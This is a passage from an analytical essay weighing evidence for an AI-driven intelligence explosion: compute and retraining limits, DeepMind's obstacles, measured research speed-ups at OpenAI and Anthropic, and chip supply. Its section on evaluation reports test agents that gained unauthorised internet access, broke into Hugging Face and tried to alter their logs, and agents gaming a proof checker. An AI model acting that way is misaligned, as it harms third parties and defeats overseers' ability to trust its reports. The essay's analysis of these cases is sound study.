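The evidence for dependence on scale is limited. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Their experiments also didn't test gains from better data, which is another major source of progress according to the essay. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Better data might keep improving models without larger training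 runs.

Some ideas are hard to recognise as useful at small scale. The essay suggests that training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, but became very important for models the size of GPT-4. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips could miss such an idea or reject it after a small-scale test.

The Forethought and Epoch AI forecasts overlap, despite their different emphases. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. The Epoch AI essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance of equally large software progress in a year.

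Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. A company could randomly give its researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. It could test whether innovations from small training runs still work in larger ones. It could also hold the algorithms fixed and change the data, to learn how much of past progress came from each. But testing an idea at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

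In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same figures. These figures would replace the crudest guess in Whitfill and Wu's data, though the experiments would still be needed.

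### The time it takes to train a model

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for each new model to finish training. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they also calculate that without such delays, the first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months and each later one about 24% less time than the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

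In that calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If training runs still took three months, several doublings would pass before any new model could use them. Training would then set the generation time, the length of one full round of improvement.

However, training runs could get shorter. A method that is twice as efficient can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. If a company uses one more doubling to halve its training time, it needs six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, which is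 a much bigger delay.

The delay is also bigger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought simulated this case with software efficiency initially doubling about once a month. Capability eventually becomes infinite in the model, which represents reaching the real limit, whatever that is. The table shows how many months this takes.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
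|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. That could give a government a year to respond instead of a few months, but it doesn't stop the acceleration.

The simulation may allow training runs to become unrealistically short. Cutting a 90-day run to one day takes a 90-fold gain in efficiency, or about six and a half doublings, and none of that gain improves the model. A company also has to divide the work among many chips at once, and Forethought warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if dividing it is difficult. Ord showed that any fixed minimum length for a run would rule out singular growth.

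According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Leading models still take months to train because companies have mostly used such gains to make models better, not to finish sooner. During an intelligence explosion, companies might favor faster training instead, since one that trained a slightly weaker model every week could overtake one that trained a stronger model every three months.

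Developers can improve an existing model without a new full training run by giving it better tools and instructions, making it run faster, or training it a little further. Forethought adds that more efficient algorithms have historically sped up both experiments and full training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how strongly training time would limit an intelligence explosion.

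### DeepMind's list of obstacles

Faster training helps little if a company has nothing new to teach its models or can't tell which one is better. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, and ways progress might continue despite them.

| Obstacle | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | AI-generated data, simulations, learning by practice, methods that need less data |
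| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Today's method isn't enough | Gradual additions, or a new method that AI helps to find |
| Research gets harder | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, learning through interaction with the world |
| Nobody can grade superhuman systems | Tests built by AI, AI help for human judges |
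| Society deliberately slows progress | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which obstacles would stop progress for years and which would only slow it. Four of the obstacles concern the software itself: data, method, concepts and grading.

### Running out of data

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and the amount they need has grown faster than people write new text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress.

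Models can write text without limit, but training them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output makes them stop improving or get worse. The promising approach is to use extra compute to produce better answers than the model usually gives, then train the model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess and Go this way. It used its current skill to guide a search for good moves, learned from the results, and then searched better.

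Training on artificial tasks works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often rely on such tasks, have begun to use at least as much compute as the initial training on human data. Data shortages therefore look like a weak obstacle in those fields. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology may have to come from slower and more expensive experiments.

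AI research is mostly digital, which helps the software loop. The loop also doesn't depend on ever more data, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data. Forethought's article on data therefore treats quality as the bigger concern. Until now, developers have improved data mainly by collecting the best of what people already know. They filter out bad text and pay experts, such as former investment bankers, to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself.

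An AI that invented a replacement for the transformer might be worse at using it than at using the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material would exist for the new method, and current models need far more examples than a person does to learn an idea. The AI could write the material itself, but that would take time and compute.

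Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping the acceleration. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 4, 3 and 2.25 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and each is still faster than the last. This holds if the slowdown is the same at every step. If making useful data became a third harder each time, every improvement would take as long as the one before and the acceleration would end. Forethought argues that the slowdown should stay roughly constant, but nobody has yet observed AI improving, across all of AI research, far beyond the human examples it learned from.

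### Is the method good enough?

Developers today usually train a very large transformer to predict data, refine it on more specific tasks and then freeze most of what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues think that scaling up this process alone won't produce AGI, let alone superintelligence. The missing abilities they name include learning continually after training, remembering over very long periods and making reliable decisions in changing situations.

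They also list faults that might go deeper. Models produce confident false statements, partly because their training data doesn't mark which statements are uncertain. Models can also treat instructions hidden in a document as if they came from the user. Records of what people did don't contain enough information about cause and effect for a model to learn reliably how to act for itself. If some of these faults come from training on large collections of existing data, fixing them could require a different method altogether.

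Later models have reduced all these faults to some degree, and additions to the existing method, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and external memory, have provided abilities that the basic design lacked. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended on a setup that kept the model's reasoning between requests. This change outside the model removed almost all its remaining errors, which suggests that at least some apparent limits of the method come from how people use it.

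That record can't show that additions will always be enough. Using more compute for reasoning improves the performance of today's models, but the gains level off fairly quickly. If progress stalled, AI could help search for a new method even before reaching AGI. Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict when such a search would succeed, so this obstacle gives little reason to be confident about whether an explosion will happen.

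### Dependence on human concepts

A more philosophical worry is that AI may be able to recombine human concepts but not invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the *abstraction barrier* and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality.

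They illustrate the idea with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but containing only the science known before Newton. Such a model would have no calculus, theory of gravity or electromagnetism, and they think it highly unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but a brilliant person with only those books probably couldn't do it either. People needed centuries of new observations and instruments to get there. The example therefore shows more about how much science depends on evidence than about a difference between people and machines.

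The strongest reason to doubt a severe version of the barrier is that in 2026 AI proved mathematical results that human experts had failed to prove. This required at least combining known ideas in ways nobody had thought of. But people had posed the problems and defined the terms, so these proofs don't show that AI can create a new field of its own. Lerchner's premise about experience is also disputed in the philosophy of mind, and a test of scientific ability couldn't settle it.

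Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward. If each AI stayed near human level, millions of them working together might still outperform any human organisation. Alternatively, AI could learn concepts from sensors and its own actions, as people do. It would then have to test its new concepts in the physical world, where it could go only as fast as chemicals react and organisms grow. It could still improve its own code quickly, but its progress in other sciences would depend on laboratory work.

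### Judging systems better than their judges

An improvement loop needs a way to decide which changes to keep. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem* and suggest it may be one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Standard tests stop being useful when every leading system gets nearly full marks. Once AI is better than people, human experts can't supply better answers for comparison, and they are too slow to check everything.

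A faulty test can also steer the loop in the wrong direction. The harder a system works to raise its score, the more likely it is to find a way that its designers never considered. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

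Genewein and colleagues describe a second case, from a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, but some agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually held a boycott.

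The researchers who ran the simulation concluded that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. This is encouraging evidence for using AI to supervise AI, but it is only one case, and the objectors didn't stop the cheating. A working system would have to keep the supervisors from joining in or being talked out of their objections.

AI could also build new tests as fast as old ones become too easy, for example by having one system set problems for another. Researchers could also judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to exhaust but give slow and irregular feedback. Neither approach solves the problem of measuring general intelligence above human level. A company could have excellent tests for programming and mathematics and still not know whether its newest model had better judgement than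 the last.

The software loop has an advantage here because part of its goal is easy to measure. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the compute, ordinary software can record the saving. It is harder to confirm that the two models are equally good at everything that matters, and that the saving will hold in a much larger model. Confirming that the saving holds may take another large training run, so automated researchers would still need chips and time even with better tests.

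## What has been measured inside AI companies

The equations for the software loop depend on numbers that only AI companies have, such as how much faster researchers work with AI and how quickly unreleased models improve. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these numbers, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The results are good evidence that AI has sped up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up can sustain itself.

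### Four measures of automation

Reports about automation often mix up four quantities:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes
- the speed-up of the research staff, meaning how many times faster they get through their work with AI than without it
- the speed-up of AI progress, meaning how much faster models improve than they used to

The first can be very large while the last is small. Suppose a research project consists of ten one-hour tasks. Four are coding, and the other six include choosing an idea, designing the experiment and interpreting the results. If AI does all the coding and the researcher spends 24 minutes in total instructing it and checking its work, the project takes 6.4 hours of the researcher's time instead of ten.

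If compute matters as much as labour and its supply doesn't change, research output rises with the square root of labour, so it becomes 1.25 times as large. If better software accounts for half of AI progress and more compute for the other half, only the software half speeds up, so overall progress is about 1.13 times as fast.

| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | 100% |
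| Share of research tasks AI completes | 40% |
| Speed-up of the research staff | 1.6 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress | 1.13 times |

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used code output to estimate how much AI had helped Anthropic's researchers. In a simple version of his argument, coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of finished projects, so a larger rise in code output would mean that AI had sped up the other work too. But this assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code. One commenter replied that AI had made it easier to test product ideas without making good ideas more common. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

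### Tasks that AI completes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compared the running time of its coding agents with the working time of its staff. Before June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. But this measures effort, so a day that an agent wastes counts as much as a day in which it solves the problem.

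The agents were also doing more kinds of work, including monitoring training runs and giving so much technical help that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. High-level planning remained a tiny part of their work, and people still chose the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its supply of compute had also grown a lot.

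OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Across all tasks, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

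The 46% figure covers only tasks researchers chose to delegate, which is its main weakness. They probably keep for themselves the tasks they expect AI to fail, so the rate is probably higher than it would be across all research. They may also delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. For the September success rates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge each result and left out cases where the outcome was unclear.

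Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of the company's AI research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates Anthropic's data on automation levels to estimate that, in late 2027, AI will become good enough at research that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI.

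The projected dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in about November 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points passes 90% in about January 2027. Both dates could be far too early if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant called any measure of AI's share of work relatively useless because AI changes what work a company does. If AI makes routine experiments easier to run, for example, a company will run many more of them. AI's share of the work then rises even if people spend as long as before on everything else.

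### The speed-up of the staff

How much AI speeds up the staff's work is closer to the quantity used in the equations, but most estimates of it rely on asking people. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model. By November, they informally reported about a twelvefold gain from internal models.

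Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the survey's respondents were given and how long they spent answering it. METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in May about an earlier Anthropic survey, which it said provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. People can easily mistake a twelvefold gain in their favourite tasks for a twelvefold gain in their whole job.

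### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the fourth quantity, the speed-up of progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the team.

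They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Way of measuring | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
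| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could explain most of the rise as a single jump when Mythos appeared.

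METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

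Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed what it could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

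An earlier disagreement shows why outside access is useful. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

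The benchmarks are a serious limitation. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training, but no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models no external tools. The doubled pace of progress on AECI may therefore apply to tasks that companies know how to train for, with less change elsewhere.

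### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the staff by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses the calculation in the ten-task example:

1. Compute contributes part of AI progress, so software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
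2. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the speed-up of labour must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its report or see the redacted evidence. She means a tenfold increase in speed, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect. With a crowding exponent of 0.6, matching the speedup would take about 46 times as many people, and Cotra doubts any number would be enough.

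The result depends heavily on the inputs. The all-developer figure of 1.4 implies a speed-up of about three before the third step, assuming software provides half of progress. But if compute has the two-thirds weight Ho and Whitfill estimated, doubling progress would require 27 times as much labour. Cotra points out that tenfold is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report. The match gives some support to both figures, but she could have chosen other reasonable assumptions and found none.

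Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Either AI research became much easier to automate than they had expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

### How long a task AI can complete

In METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

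To calculate a time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the predicted rate is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model often finishes several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. Models also do considerably worse when METR judges the overall quality of their work instead of only whether it passes an automatic check.

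The new report also covers tests of judgement, which is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures may not last long.

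According to Newsroom America, the earlier version of the plot showed a doubling about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. The increase to tenfold is much smaller than the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic. Both results can be correct, because they use different scales and the time-horizon report leaves out unreleased models. But the time horizon alone is little evidence of an acceleration, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research.

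### Naam's sceptical reading

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He reasons that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He adds that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing, and that he saw no runaway acceleration in the data. He still expects AI to improve very quickly, and he acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated it.

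METR's report, published six weeks later, is strong evidence against the part of Naam's argument about acceleration, at least at Anthropic. Naam could reply that progress across all developers was only 1.4 times as fast, and that one faster year is not a runaway process. The other findings support his view of research. OpenAI's agents often needed human help with longer tasks, and METR's models failed to design a useful evaluation. Spending on AI per median researcher at OpenAI also roughly quadrupled between August and the November report, which fits his point about resources.

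Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself is harder to defend. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger, because each point of capability raised research productivity by at most 9% and about 15% is needed. The 9% is probably too high, so the true gap could be wider. But if the staff speed-up really rose from under twofold to about tenfold during 2026, the loop is much closer to sustaining itself than Naam thinks.

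His argument that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress is consistent with METR's finding, and Cotra makes nearly the same point in her third step. The two disagree about whether AI's contribution is growing fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. One year of faster progress isn't enough evidence to settle that.

### Patel's replies to objections

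The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he first addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel largely agrees that current models are worse than people at almost every job. He thinks AI research is an exception because it has many measurable goals, and that success there would produce models that are better at everything else. He imagines a future model making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

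The data support the first half of this reply. Agents complete many research tasks at OpenAI even though they would struggle in many other jobs. The second half goes far beyond what anyone has measured. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel is describing about six years of progress in one year, while METR found about two.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure on which an AI can improve without cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist. A language model's errors in predicting unseen text are easy to calculate, and developers could also test how quickly an AI learns an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods developed for one narrow goal often work for many others. The transformer, for example, was invented for machine translation but also turned out to be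 good at generating text and images.

METR's evaluation task supports Wu's side of this disagreement, because the models could not design a measure well. Patel could reply that people need to design only a few good measures and AI can do the rest. That may be enough for a period of very fast progress, but people would have to keep designing new measures as the old ones stopped being useful.

Wu's objection also concerns data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial data. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other subjects, so AI systems could do it too. This is a good reply for initial training on text,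 but it is less convincing for later training on specialised work, where developers have paid experts to supply examples.

### What r above or below 1 would look like

The clearest sign that r, the returns to software research, was above 1 would be a series of software doublings that each took less time than the last while AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. No company has published such a series, because compute keeps growing and people still do part of the research.

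Growing compute can hide the difference. The table shows how many times a year the software equation predicts software will double later on, assuming that AI already does all the research and that software initially doubles twice a year.

| Returns (r) | Crowding exponent (λ) | Compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | fixed | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
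| 0.8 | 0.6 | fixed | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | doubles yearly | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | doubles yearly | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

With fixed compute, the difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 is obvious within a year. If compute doubles every year, progress speeds up in both cases, and the results are almost identical for three years. Later, the pace levels off at four doublings a year with r at 0.8 but keeps rising with r at 1.2. A crowding exponent of 0.15 is low, but nobody has measured the true value in an automated laboratory.

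This problem remains even though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute that grows at its usual rate still adds to research every year. Gradual automation has a similar effect. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up even if r is below 1, then slows once there is little left to automate. One year at twice the old pace is consistent with both cases.

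OpenAI's experience in August is a small piece of evidence that compute remains scarce. New security rules cut the chips allocated to training runs with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments that needed chips, and they used the freed ones for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

### Better measurements

Companies could make their figures much more useful without publishing their methods. OpenAI has started to classify agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Success rates for each stage would show whether people were still needed mainly for decisions, which a single percentage for all tasks can't show.

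Companies could ask their staff about speed more precisely. They could ask how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to get the same results (*serial labour acceleration*), or how many times more staff the company would need (the parallel version). The answers can differ greatly, as Cotra's example shows, so a company that reports a "tenfold gain" should say which it means. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish the exact question and say how seriously they take the answers.

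Surveys and task counts can't measure r, however. Measuring it would take experiments such as those Ho and Whitfill propose. A company could also give one research group a fixed set of chips and the newest AI researchers for a year, and publish how long each successive gain in efficiency took.

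## Limits of chips, energy and physics

The global stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). People still do most of the work behind that growth. If AI took over that work, two slower feedback loops could add to the software loop.

### The two hardware loops

In the chip-design loop, AI designs a better chip, existing factories make it, and the new chips run more AI designers. In the chip-production loop, AI helps build and equip more factories, so the world gets more chips even if the design stays the same.

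The design loop has started in a small way. Genewein and colleagues list circuit improvements for production chips among AI's achievements so far. Ideas are unlikely to run out soon, since estimates of r for computing hardware are far above 1. The delay between having an idea and running AI on the finished chip matters more than a shortage of ideas.

A better chip design helps only as new chips become a larger share of the stock. At present this happens quickly, because when the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new by the end. If AI doubled the power of each new chip, the stock would grow fivefold that year instead of threefold. But if factories were adding only 25% to the stock each year, the same design would raise that growth to just 50%. The design loop therefore works best while production is also growing fast.

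Chip designers have little or no room left to gain speed by using fewer bits in each calculation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, a gain of up to about eightfold. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which is growth of about 32% a year. Genewein and colleagues use 50%, but the lower rate would still leave their estimate of growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year.

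### From a design to a working data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and sits beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package, and the finished chips go into data centres with enough power and cooling to run them.

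| Step | Recent timing | What better AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A major Nvidia design about every two years | Most of the work, which happens on computers |
| New fabrication plant | Three to five years | Planning and fault-finding, but little of the construction |
| Memory | Shortage from 2025 to at least the end of 2027 | The share of chips that work |
| Packaging | Severe shortage eased within about a year | The share of packages that work |
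| Installing finished chips | Weeks to six months | Scheduling and testing |
| New large data centre with power | Often several years | Site selection, permit applications and grid planning |

The last column is a judgement about the kind of work involved, since nobody has measured how much AI would shorten each step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the time needed for a new chip plant at three to five years, but urgency can shorten that. On its October earnings call, TSMC announced another plant in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement (Zhang, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC also brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027.

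Data centres can be built quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 200,000 in under six months. Power can take longer to arrange. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about European AI policy, predicts that large new sites will take several years even if all goes well. It suggests reusing old industrial sites, some of which already have grid connections of a gigawatt (a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor).

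AI could probably increase chip production most by getting more out of existing plants. If 60% of a plant's chips worked and AI raised that to 90%, the plant would deliver 50% more working chips without a new building. But learning how to do this requires test batches, and an advanced wafer takes months to go through the plant. An AGI that arrived in 2028 could improve the chips made in 2029 and 2030, but companies would already have decided on most of the plants making them.

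### Supply in late 2026

Suppliers cannot keep up with demand. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise this capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years even with these increases, and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

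ASML's planned growth is slower than the growth in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Chip makers can make up the difference for a while by improving their designs, using the machines they already own and devoting more of their capacity to AI.

AI companies can get more of the main processors by outbidding the makers of other products for manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, computers and other products. But the four designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, so AI companies can't get much more of it by outbidding others.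 Memory had become about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines.

Analysts disagree about which shortage is worst. Epoch AI names memory, while Enverus, an energy consultancy, named packaging in June. According to Longport, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expected a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where plants make chips, to be the biggest problem in wafer production in 2026 and 2027. He thought a shortage of lithography machines might become the biggest problem later. The worst shortage has already shifted once, from packaging to memory, so an AI that fixed one step might raise total output only a little before another step limited it.

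TSMC is responding with nearly 25 construction projects and a record $60–64 billion of investment in 2026. Zhang reports that analysts on average expected about $75 billion for 2027. That would be about a fifth more, a much smaller increase than the growth in AI compute.

The International Energy Agency projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, with use by AI-focused centres tripling (cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Better chips don't reduce the total, because companies spend the savings on more chips. The work that leading chips do per watt and per dollar is growing at about the same rate, roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips therefore adds about as much demand for electricity as before.

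### How much AI compute could there be by 2030?

Forecasters often measure AI compute by the power that data centres can draw. Europe 2031 projects a rise from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of lithography. It bases this on a forecast of 300 gigawatts in 2030 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted 435 gigawatts a year earlier.

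These figures conflict with the International Energy Agency's. If 300 gigawatts of AI data centres ran at two-thirds of full power, they would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice what the agency expects for all the world's data centres combined. The table converts both forecasts into growth in compute over five years, assuming the 40% annual gain in efficiency applies to the whole stock of chips.

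| Assumption | Growth in power | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency's projection for AI-focused centres | 3 times | 16 times |
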